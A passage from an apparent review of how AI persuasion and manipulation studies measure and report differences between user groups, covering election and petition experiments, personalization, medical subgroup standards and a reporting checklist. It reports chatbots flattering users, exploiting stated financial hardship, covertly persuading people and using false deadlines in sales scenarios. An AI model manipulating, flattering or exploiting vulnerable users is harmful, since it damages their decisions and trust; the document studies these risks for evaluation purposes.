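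Even this pattern doesn't appear in every study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, ran two experiments with 10,417 Americans. The second covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and the effects among people who had opposed the AI's position were similar to those in the whole sample. Americans may have firmer views on these three issues than Britons have on most of the 707 issues. The study also measured the outcome on a five-point scale, which can miss small changes.

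### Tests planned in advance

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied elections in the US, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates. Participants rated their preference on a scale where 100 meant full support for the more right-wing candidate (Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki). Before seeing the data, the researchers preregistered a test of whether the gap between the two groups depended on participants' initial preference.

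| Election | Participants | Gap between the arms | Change in the gap per standard deviation towards the right-wing candidate | p-value | Smallest difference between two equal halves detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 0.8 (0.04 to 1.5) | 0.04 | 2.5 points |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) | 0.41 | 7.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) | 0.23 | 9.3 points |

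(The last column is calculated from the published standard errors. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI, which only some of the participants used.)

All three estimates suggest that the AI had slightly more influence on people who favoured the right-wing candidate. But only the American estimate is statistically significant, and it gives a difference of only about 1.5 points between two people two standard deviations apart. The Polish estimate changed sign, to −2.5, when the AI had no personal information about participants. These comparisons also have no neutral arm, so a group moved 4 points by one AI and 0 by the other looks the same as a group moved 2 points by each.

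The researchers also planned to test whether the AI's effect on people's likelihood of voting depended on how likely they already were to vote. It did among Trump supporters. When the researchers split this group after seeing the data, the pro-Trump AI raised the likelihood by 4.0 points more than the pro-Harris AI did among those who started below 100%, and by 0.8 points more among those who started at 100%. The researchers attribute this difference to a ceiling effect, since more than half of the Trump supporters started at 100%. None of the four corresponding tests in Canada and Poland was significant.

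### Results from searching the data

For Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also used causal forests, a method that repeatedly splits participants by the traits that best separate people with large effects from people with small ones. In Canada, trust in AI ranked highest of 19 traits, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland, age ranked highest of 18 traits, and older people were persuaded less, the opposite of what many evaluators might expect.

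The researchers rightly label these analyses exploratory. They counted a trait as important if its score was above the average for all traits, so at least one trait will almost always qualify, even if the AI affects everyone equally. The top trait also differed between the two countries. As the table shows, neither experiment could reliably detect a difference smaller than about 7 points, even for a single trait chosen in advance. Trust in AI is a plausible source of vulnerability, but another study would have to specify that hypothesis in advance and test it.

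The effect also varied by policy, but participants discussed the policy they had chosen as most important to them, so the variation may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each policy.

A smaller experiment from the same project shows how hard it is to separate how persuadable people are from how good the arguments they heard were. The AI discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic substances with 501 people. It moved 99 strong opponents 14.8 points towards the proposal, compared with their control condition, and moved 209 strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. The difference of 9.3 points has a standard error of about 4.7 (p = 0.05), and on a related question about legalization the difference was 12 points (p = 0.009). The opponents moved nearly three times as far on the proposal, but they heard arguments for legalization while the supporters heard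 arguments against it, so the AI may simply have had better arguments on one side.

### Changing minds and prompting action

People whose opinions are hardest to change may be the easiest to persuade to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments. The AI tried to get each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects such as child poverty or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

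In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared people who already supported the petition with everyone else. Opinions moved mainly among the non-supporters, while signing rose mainly among the supporters. A further check suggested that this difference didn't arise because supporters' opinions were already near the top of the scale. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar pattern in their American election experiment, where the AI mostly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters and mostly raised the likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters.

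An evaluator who measured only beliefs would therefore conclude that sympathizers are safe, but measuring only actions could lead to the opposite conclusion. The AI's effect on beliefs also did little to predict its effect on actions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect on signing it.

Neither result shows who is vulnerable to harm. Someone who already wants to protect trees and signs a petition after a seven-minute chat may be glad of the reminder. The finding matters more if the action is costly, such as putting savings into an investment the user already liked.

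Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also report that their results hold after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. Adjustment alone doesn't test whether effects differ between groups, so this isn't evidence that the AI affects old and young people equally.

### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that information moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If an argument moves Democrats from 70 to 75 on a scale of support, it should move Republicans who start at 30 to about 35. The groups still disagree afterwards. Theories of politically motivated reasoning predict instead that people will resist facts that threaten their own side's views.

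Much of the evidence from before AI chatbots supports Coppock. In 2020, he, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck analysed 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that partisans were just as receptive to an argument when their own party's leader took the other side.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also cite evidence that effects measured in samples of online workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. This suggests that the same messages work best in both, but it doesn't show that both groups are equally easy to persuade. If one group's views shifted twice as far in response to every message, the correlation would still be perfect.

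There are other reasons not to extend the thesis to every comparison of vulnerability:

- **Knowledge can matter.** David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2023 that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about. A group that knows little about pensions might likewise move further in a conversation about pensions.
- **Small effects leave little room for differences.** If an advertisement moves one group by 0.5 points and another by 1 point, the effects look similar. If the same twofold ratio held for AI conversations, the effects might be 6 and 12 points.
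- **The thesis is about information.** A false deadline or an appeal to loneliness may affect people much more unequally than a fact about immigration does. The large experiments can't test this well, because they measure the effect of whole conversations, which mix good arguments with inaccurate claims.

Coppock's thesis is still a sensible starting point for comparing broad groups of adults. If a political chatbot appears to shift one party's voters three times as far as the other's, an evaluator should first suspect that the difference comes from the arguments, the measurement scale or chance.

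### What tailoring can reveal

If different people respond to different messages, an AI that knows its user should be more persuasive. Experiments on personalization therefore provide indirect evidence about group differences, but only in which messages persuade each group.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Best single message for everyone | Best message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups prefer different messages | A: 12 points, B: 6 points | A: 6 points, B: 12 points | 9 points on average | 12 points on average |
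| Group A is easier to move | A: 12 points, B: 6 points | A: 10 points, B: 5 points | 9 points on average | 9 points on average |

In the first row, tailoring adds 3 points. In the second, group A is twice as vulnerable, but tailoring adds nothing because message 1 works best for both groups. A small benefit from tailoring therefore suggests that groups don't differ much in which message suits them, but one group could still be easier to persuade with any message.

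Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three forms of personalization. In one, they added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's prompt. In another, they trained models on conversations that included personal data. In the third, a second model used personal data to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Overall, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of about 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers conclude that people differ little in how they respond to different messages. That may be right, but the models may also have made poor use of the information they were given.

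Three other studies from 2024 give conflicting results:

- Sandra Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. Their studies had 1,788 participants in total.
- Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 demographic and political data on 8,587 people. Tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not significant.
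- Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal data, participants had about 80% higher odds of moving towards its view than towards a human opponent's. Without the data, its advantage over humans was smaller and not significant, which doesn't by itself show that the data helped.

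Sample size probably explains some of the conflict. If the true benefit is half a point, a study of 820 people is far too small to detect it reliably, and a significant result would probably exaggerate it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Several of the outcomes used by Matz and colleagues were people's own ratings of the messages, and Chen and colleagues note that messages people rate as persuasive are often no better at changing minds. Finally, the studies tailored different kinds of messages to different traits. Matching a message about a phone to the reader's personality may help more than matching an argument about taxes to the reader's age.

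Even an AI without personal data soon learns something about the user in conversation, which shrinks the benefit of having the data in advance. In the Polish experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, for example, the gap between the two arms was 9.9 points with personal data and 8.4 without. The difference of about 1.6 points has a 95% interval from −2.9 to 6.0, so the result is consistent with personal data either increasing persuasion or having no effect.

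The *Science* study's estimate is precise, but it is still an average. If tailoring added 10 points for 4% of people and nothing for anyone else, the average benefit would be 0.4 points, almost exactly the study's estimate.

### People the experiments leave out

All these experiments recruited adults who chose to take online surveys for money. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues required fluent English and excluded anyone who failed a short writing test. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check. These rules improve the data but also tend to exclude people who are confused, severely ill or in crisis. Neither study included anyone under 18, so neither provides evidence about minors.

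Leaving a small group of easily persuaded people out of an online panel would barely change the average effect. Suppose a chatbot moves 98% of the population by 9 points and the remaining 2% by 30. The true average is 9.4 points, and a panel without the 2% would give 9.0.

The conversations were also short, about nine minutes in the *Science* study and seven in the petition experiments. At least a third of the effect remained after a month in the *Science* study, and more than half remained after five weeks in the first experiment of Chen and colleagues. But neither result shows what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot for hours every day and may come to trust it more.

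Paying people to take part also removes differences in how likely each group is to encounter the message. Chen and colleagues point out that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that reaching them is the harder part of a political campaign. Suppose 20% of lonely people and 5% of others ask a chatbot about their savings, and it moves everyone who asks by 5 points. An experiment would correctly find equal effects. Outside the experiment, the average shift would be 1 point among lonely people and 0.25 among others.

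### Evidence on distress and heavy use

Records of real conversations include many of the people whom panels miss. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations shows developers which topics to check for harm. But it had no control arm, and the researchers judged the potential for harm from transcripts, without following what happened to the users. If conversations with people in difficulty show more potential for harm, the same answer may affect these people more, which would make them easier to sway. But they may also ask riskier questions or get worse answers, and neither would mean that they are easier to sway.

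Trials of emotional reliance follow people for longer. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of text and voice. To find out whether lonely people are more vulnerable to either, researchers would have to test whether its effect depends on how lonely people were at the start.

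Researchers can also write messages as if from a user in distress and see how models respond, as Jiang and colleagues did with customers who said they were short of money. This gives good evidence of how prone the models are to exploit hardship. But nobody in hardship read the replies, so the study can't show how well the exploitation would have worked.

Directly testing how well manipulation works on people in crisis would expose them to it, which no ethics committee should allow. Researchers could instead randomly assign protection against manipulation. For example, a developer planning to introduce a safeguard against flattery could first give it to a random half of consenting adult users. Researchers could then compare how much the safeguard reduces harmful decisions between users who did and did not report distress beforehand. A larger reduction in the distressed group would show that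 flattery had harmed these users more, but this could be because they were flattered more often, because they were more susceptible to flattery, or both.

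## What should a report on subgroup differences contain?

Readers often can't check a claim about user groups because the report leaves out the numbers they need. Even the largest persuasion experiment doesn't show the AI's effect by age or education. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades and written rules that AI evaluators can use.

### What medical journals ask for

Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, checked 97 trials published over one year in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that 59 reported subgroup analyses. In 40 of the 59, readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had planned any of these analyses before seeing the data, and only 16 reported an interaction test for every analysis. Researchers in 15 trials claimed that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup.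 Four of these claims rested only on separate results within each subgroup, and two of the 15 trials warned readers about multiple comparisons.

The journal's guidance gives each part of an article its own task:

- **Abstract:** mention a subgroup result only if the analysis was planned, used a primary outcome and takes account of all the other planned subgroup analyses.
- **Methods:** state how many analyses the researchers planned, how many they added later and how many of each they report.
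- **Results:** give the interaction test together with the effect and confidence interval in each subgroup.
- **Discussion:** cite other studies that support or contradict the result.

The rule for abstracts may matter most for AI evaluations, because many people will read a sentence such as "older users are more vulnerable" without ever seeing the table it is based on.

CONSORT, a checklist for randomized trials, covers subgroups more briefly. In the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), Hopewell, Chan and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish planned subgroup analyses from later ones and to report both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

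### Judging credibility with ICEMAN

CONSORT lists what researchers should report, while *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) helps readers decide whether to believe a reported subgroup difference. For a single trial, ICEMAN has five core questions, each with four possible answers. Most of the questions suit AI evaluations with some changes.

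| Question | Most credible answer | Least credible answer | Use in AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in an earlier protocol | No, or they predicted the opposite | Applies if they wrote the prediction before running the conversations they analyse |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Strong evidence from a similar trial | Earlier evidence points the other way | Applies, but results from an older model or the same simulator count for less |
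| What is the p-value of the interaction test? | 0.005 or less | Above 0.05 | Applies to experiments with a control arm; tests with personas must also allow for clustering |
| Did they test few traits, or correct for the number? | Three or fewer in a protocol, or a correction | More than ten without a correction | Applies, but alternative prompts, outcomes and judge models count too |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They used the full range of values | They chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference | Applies to age or income, but not to country |

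The reader then rates the difference as having very low, low, moderate or high credibility. One answer in the least credible category usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low. For example, the finding that older Poles were less easily persuaded came from an exploratory search through 18 traits. The finding therefore gets the least credible answer to the first and fourth questions and can be rated no higher than low.

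ICEMAN also requires researchers to measure the trait before or at randomization, unless the treatment can't change it, as with age. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial in which intensive insulin treatment seemed to increase deaths among patients with short stays in intensive care and reduce them among those with longer stays. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable. Studies with simulated users can break this rule even when the users' stated age is fixed, because user drift can change their unstated traits after the conversation begins.

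A difference between personas could pass all five of ICEMAN's core questions and still be caused by one persona's friendlier biography or by a biased judge. ICEMAN was designed for trials with real patients, so none of its core questions covers either problem.

ICEMAN also has a weakness for safety work. A rating of very low credibility carries the label "very likely no effect modification" and the advice to use the overall effect for every subgroup. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* finds no significant difference between rural and mixed settings (p = 0.94) and assigns this label, but adds that ICEMAN is not intended to rule out a true difference. An evaluator who applied the label to a small study of disabled users could leave them without protection they need. She needs an equivalence test to conclude that a group is no more vulnerable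 than others.

### Standards for AI evaluations

Existing standards for AI cover many of the same points but give little guidance on comparing groups of users. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims. Researchers use it to report which population their claim is about, how they sampled it, how much data is missing and where they don't expect the findings to hold. No item requires results by user group, although the guidelines include a warning that studying differences between people generally takes a large sample.

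*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Several would improve a report on manipulation. For example, developers should say whether they checked an automated grader against human graders, what results would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. The criteria don't cover user groups, which matter much less when the test consists of questions about laboratory work.

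The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on statistical models for AI evaluations in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies between a claim about ten personas and a claim about older users in general, though NIST's summary applies it only to test questions.

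The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these documents that deals directly with manipulation. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also describe how each risk could cause real-world harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.

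The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics but doesn't explain how to test for or report a difference between user groups. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting on how to make manipulation scenarios realistic for chatbots, third-party applications and AI agents. These scenarios would be a natural place to specify which users a developer should test.

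### What developers publish

McCaslin and colleagues found that many developers' reports on new models give too little information about how the developers ran their tests. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update that flattered users doesn't compare groups. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation is much more detailed. It reports the group sizes, the number of comparisons and the task materials, but not the control rate or the AI's effect in each country. One extra table would supply both, with 108 rates (three countries, three arms and 12 combinations of subject and outcome) and the number of people behind each.

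### A reporting list

The following list is based on the medical and AI standards and the errors described in earlier sections. The last three items apply only to studies that use personas, simulated users or judge models.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim concerns propensity, efficacy or the model's resistance to misuse | Each calls for different evidence and a different remedy |
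| The exact model version, system prompt and active safeguards | An update can change the result |
| How the evaluator defined each group, and when she chose the cut-offs | A cut-off chosen after seeing the data can create a difference |
| How many people started and finished in each group and arm | Unequal dropout can create or hide a difference |
| The outcome in every group and arm, in its original units | Readers can separate the AI's effect from ordinary habits and calculate other measures |
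| The difference in effects, with an interval | The interval shows which differences the data can't rule out |
| The smallest difference that would matter, chosen in advance | A significant difference may be trivial, and a non-significant one may be serious |
| Every comparison, including discarded prompts, outcomes and judges | Chance produces more false findings as the number of attempts grows |
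| Which analyses were planned | A pattern found by searching the data needs a new test |
| Full persona texts, the number of personas and scenarios, and any placebo results | The wording may explain the gap, and many conversations may come from only a few personas |
| How simulated users compare with real members of each group | The simulator may exaggerate or hide differences |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group, with the number of human labels | Unequal scoring errors can look like unequal vulnerability |

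### A model results paragraph

Suppose researchers test whether a sales chatbot affects people differently by age and education. Participants either talk to the chatbot or read a neutral leaflet, then decide whether to buy a useless supplement. The researchers could report the results like this:

> We randomized 2,460 adults, and 2,400 finished. Fifteen people dropped out of each arm in each age group. Among people aged 65 or over, 90 of 600 (15%) bought the supplement after reading the leaflet and 180 of 600 (30%) after talking to the chatbot, an effect of 15.0 percentage points (95% interval 10.4 to 19.6). Among younger people, the figures were 84 of 600 (14%) and 120 of 600 (20%), an effect of 6.0 points (1.8 to 10.2). The effect was 9.0 points larger in the older group (2.7 to 15.3; p = 0.010 after Holm correction for two preregistered comparisons), but the true difference could be below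 5 points, the smallest difference we had decided would matter. Among people without a degree, purchases rose from 98 of 650 (15.1%) to 169 of 650 (26.0%), and among graduates from 76 of 550 (13.8%) to 131 of 550 (23.8%). The effects differed by 0.9 points (−5.4 to 7.2; p = 0.77). This result is inconclusive because the interval includes differences of more than 5 points in either direction. We made no other subgroup comparisons. All participants came from an online panel and used the same version of the chatbot, so the results may not apply to people in crisis or to later versions.

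A press release that said "AI manipulates the elderly, whatever their education" would misrepresent both results. The chatbot sold the supplement to younger people too, and the study can't rule out a meaningful difference by education. Because the study measured purchases, it also doesn't show whether the chatbot used manipulation or honest persuasion.

A report should give null results as much detail as positive ones. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses the same reporting template for every experiment. When an effect on accuracy isn't significant, it adds a Bayesian estimate of the effect, so readers get more than a non-significant test result.

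### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect the data. A plan for comparing groups should name the groups, cut-offs, outcome, scale and test, and predict which group the AI will affect more. It should also specify the model version, prompts and judge.

Medical researchers often plan subgroup comparisons without predicting the direction of the difference. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* examined 356 plans for studies that pool patients' data from several trials. It found that 94% of the plans included a comparison of effects between groups or between versions of a treatment, but only 4% predicted its direction. Among the 166 studies with a published report, 77% of reports omitted at least one planned analysis and 60% included unplanned ones. Preregistration therefore helps most when someone checks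 the report against the plan.

Simulated users make it even easier to get around a plan. An evaluator can run a thousand conversations in an afternoon, notice a gap between groups and then register a prediction that it exists. As with any screening result, she has to test the prediction on new conversations. Wang and colleagues also warn researchers not to plan a long list of subgroup analyses in the mistaken belief that planning them removes the problem of multiple comparisons.

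Researchers disagree about how to report analyses they didn't plan. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* advises against giving p-values for hypotheses suggested by the data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) names the main tests it corrects for multiple comparisons, labels the rest exploratory and gives their uncorrected p-values. The second approach gives readers more information, but some will treat an uncorrected p-value of 0.03 as a finding despite the label. A reasonable compromise is to report the estimate and its confidence interval, along with the number of exploratory analyses.

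### Releasing data and repeating the test

Evaluators should release their prompts, code and counts when they publish the report. Promises to share data later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it.

Transcripts with simulated users raise few privacy concerns, so evaluators can usually publish them in full. Transcripts with real participants may reveal their health, debts or family problems even after their names are removed. For these, evaluators can publish the counts for each group and arm, and give approved researchers controlled access to the conversations. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest releasing artificial data that resemble the originals. Others can use these data to check that the code runs, but not to confirm that the original result is correct.

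Repeating the test on a second model version shows whether a difference persists after an update. Suppose the developer of the sales chatbot changes it and repeats the experiment with the same number of new participants. The difference between age groups falls from 9 points to 3, with a standard error of 3.2 points each time. The fall of 6 points isn't significant (p = 0.19), so the two versions may be equally unfair to older users. The developer therefore can't conclude that the update fixed the problem just because the new difference isn't significant (p = 0.35). To show that the update helped, the developer has to test the change in the difference, which takes a larger sample.

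### Cost, false precision, stigma and misuse

Most of the items listed above take little time to report, because evaluators already have the group sizes, prompts and control rates. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers work to tight commercial schedules, but found that many of their own reporting criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Recruiting enough people and labelling enough transcripts take more time and money. A developer that can't do this before release can still publish a narrower claim, such as "the model used more false deadlines with these 20 personas".

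A more serious concern is that a long table of intervals can make a weak study look rigorous. The intervals don't account for errors from a biased judge or an unrepresentative panel, so evaluators should describe the main sources of bias alongside the intervals and estimate their size where possible. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that a report can meet their standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed, and the same is true of the list above.

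Publishing a difference can also stigmatize a group. In the invented study, readers may conclude that older people are gullible, although 70% of those who talked to the chatbot refused the supplement. A developer might respond by restricting what older users can ask, which would penalize them for the chatbot's behaviour. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting how much the groups overlap and describing what the chatbot did. Withholding the result would avoid the stigma but make it harder for older users and regulators to demand a safer product.

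A report on subgroup differences could also help someone who wants to manipulate people, and how much it helps depends on the detail it gives. Fraudsters already target older people, so they learn little from reading that a chatbot sold more supplements to older users. A tested script, with its success rate among recently widowed users, would be far more useful to them.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving hazardous details from chemical and biological tests to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. Evaluators of manipulation could do the same with their most effective scripts while still publishing the group sizes, rates and intervals. Outside researchers then couldn't check whether the wording of a withheld script caused the difference between groups, so the independent body would need the expertise and time to check this.
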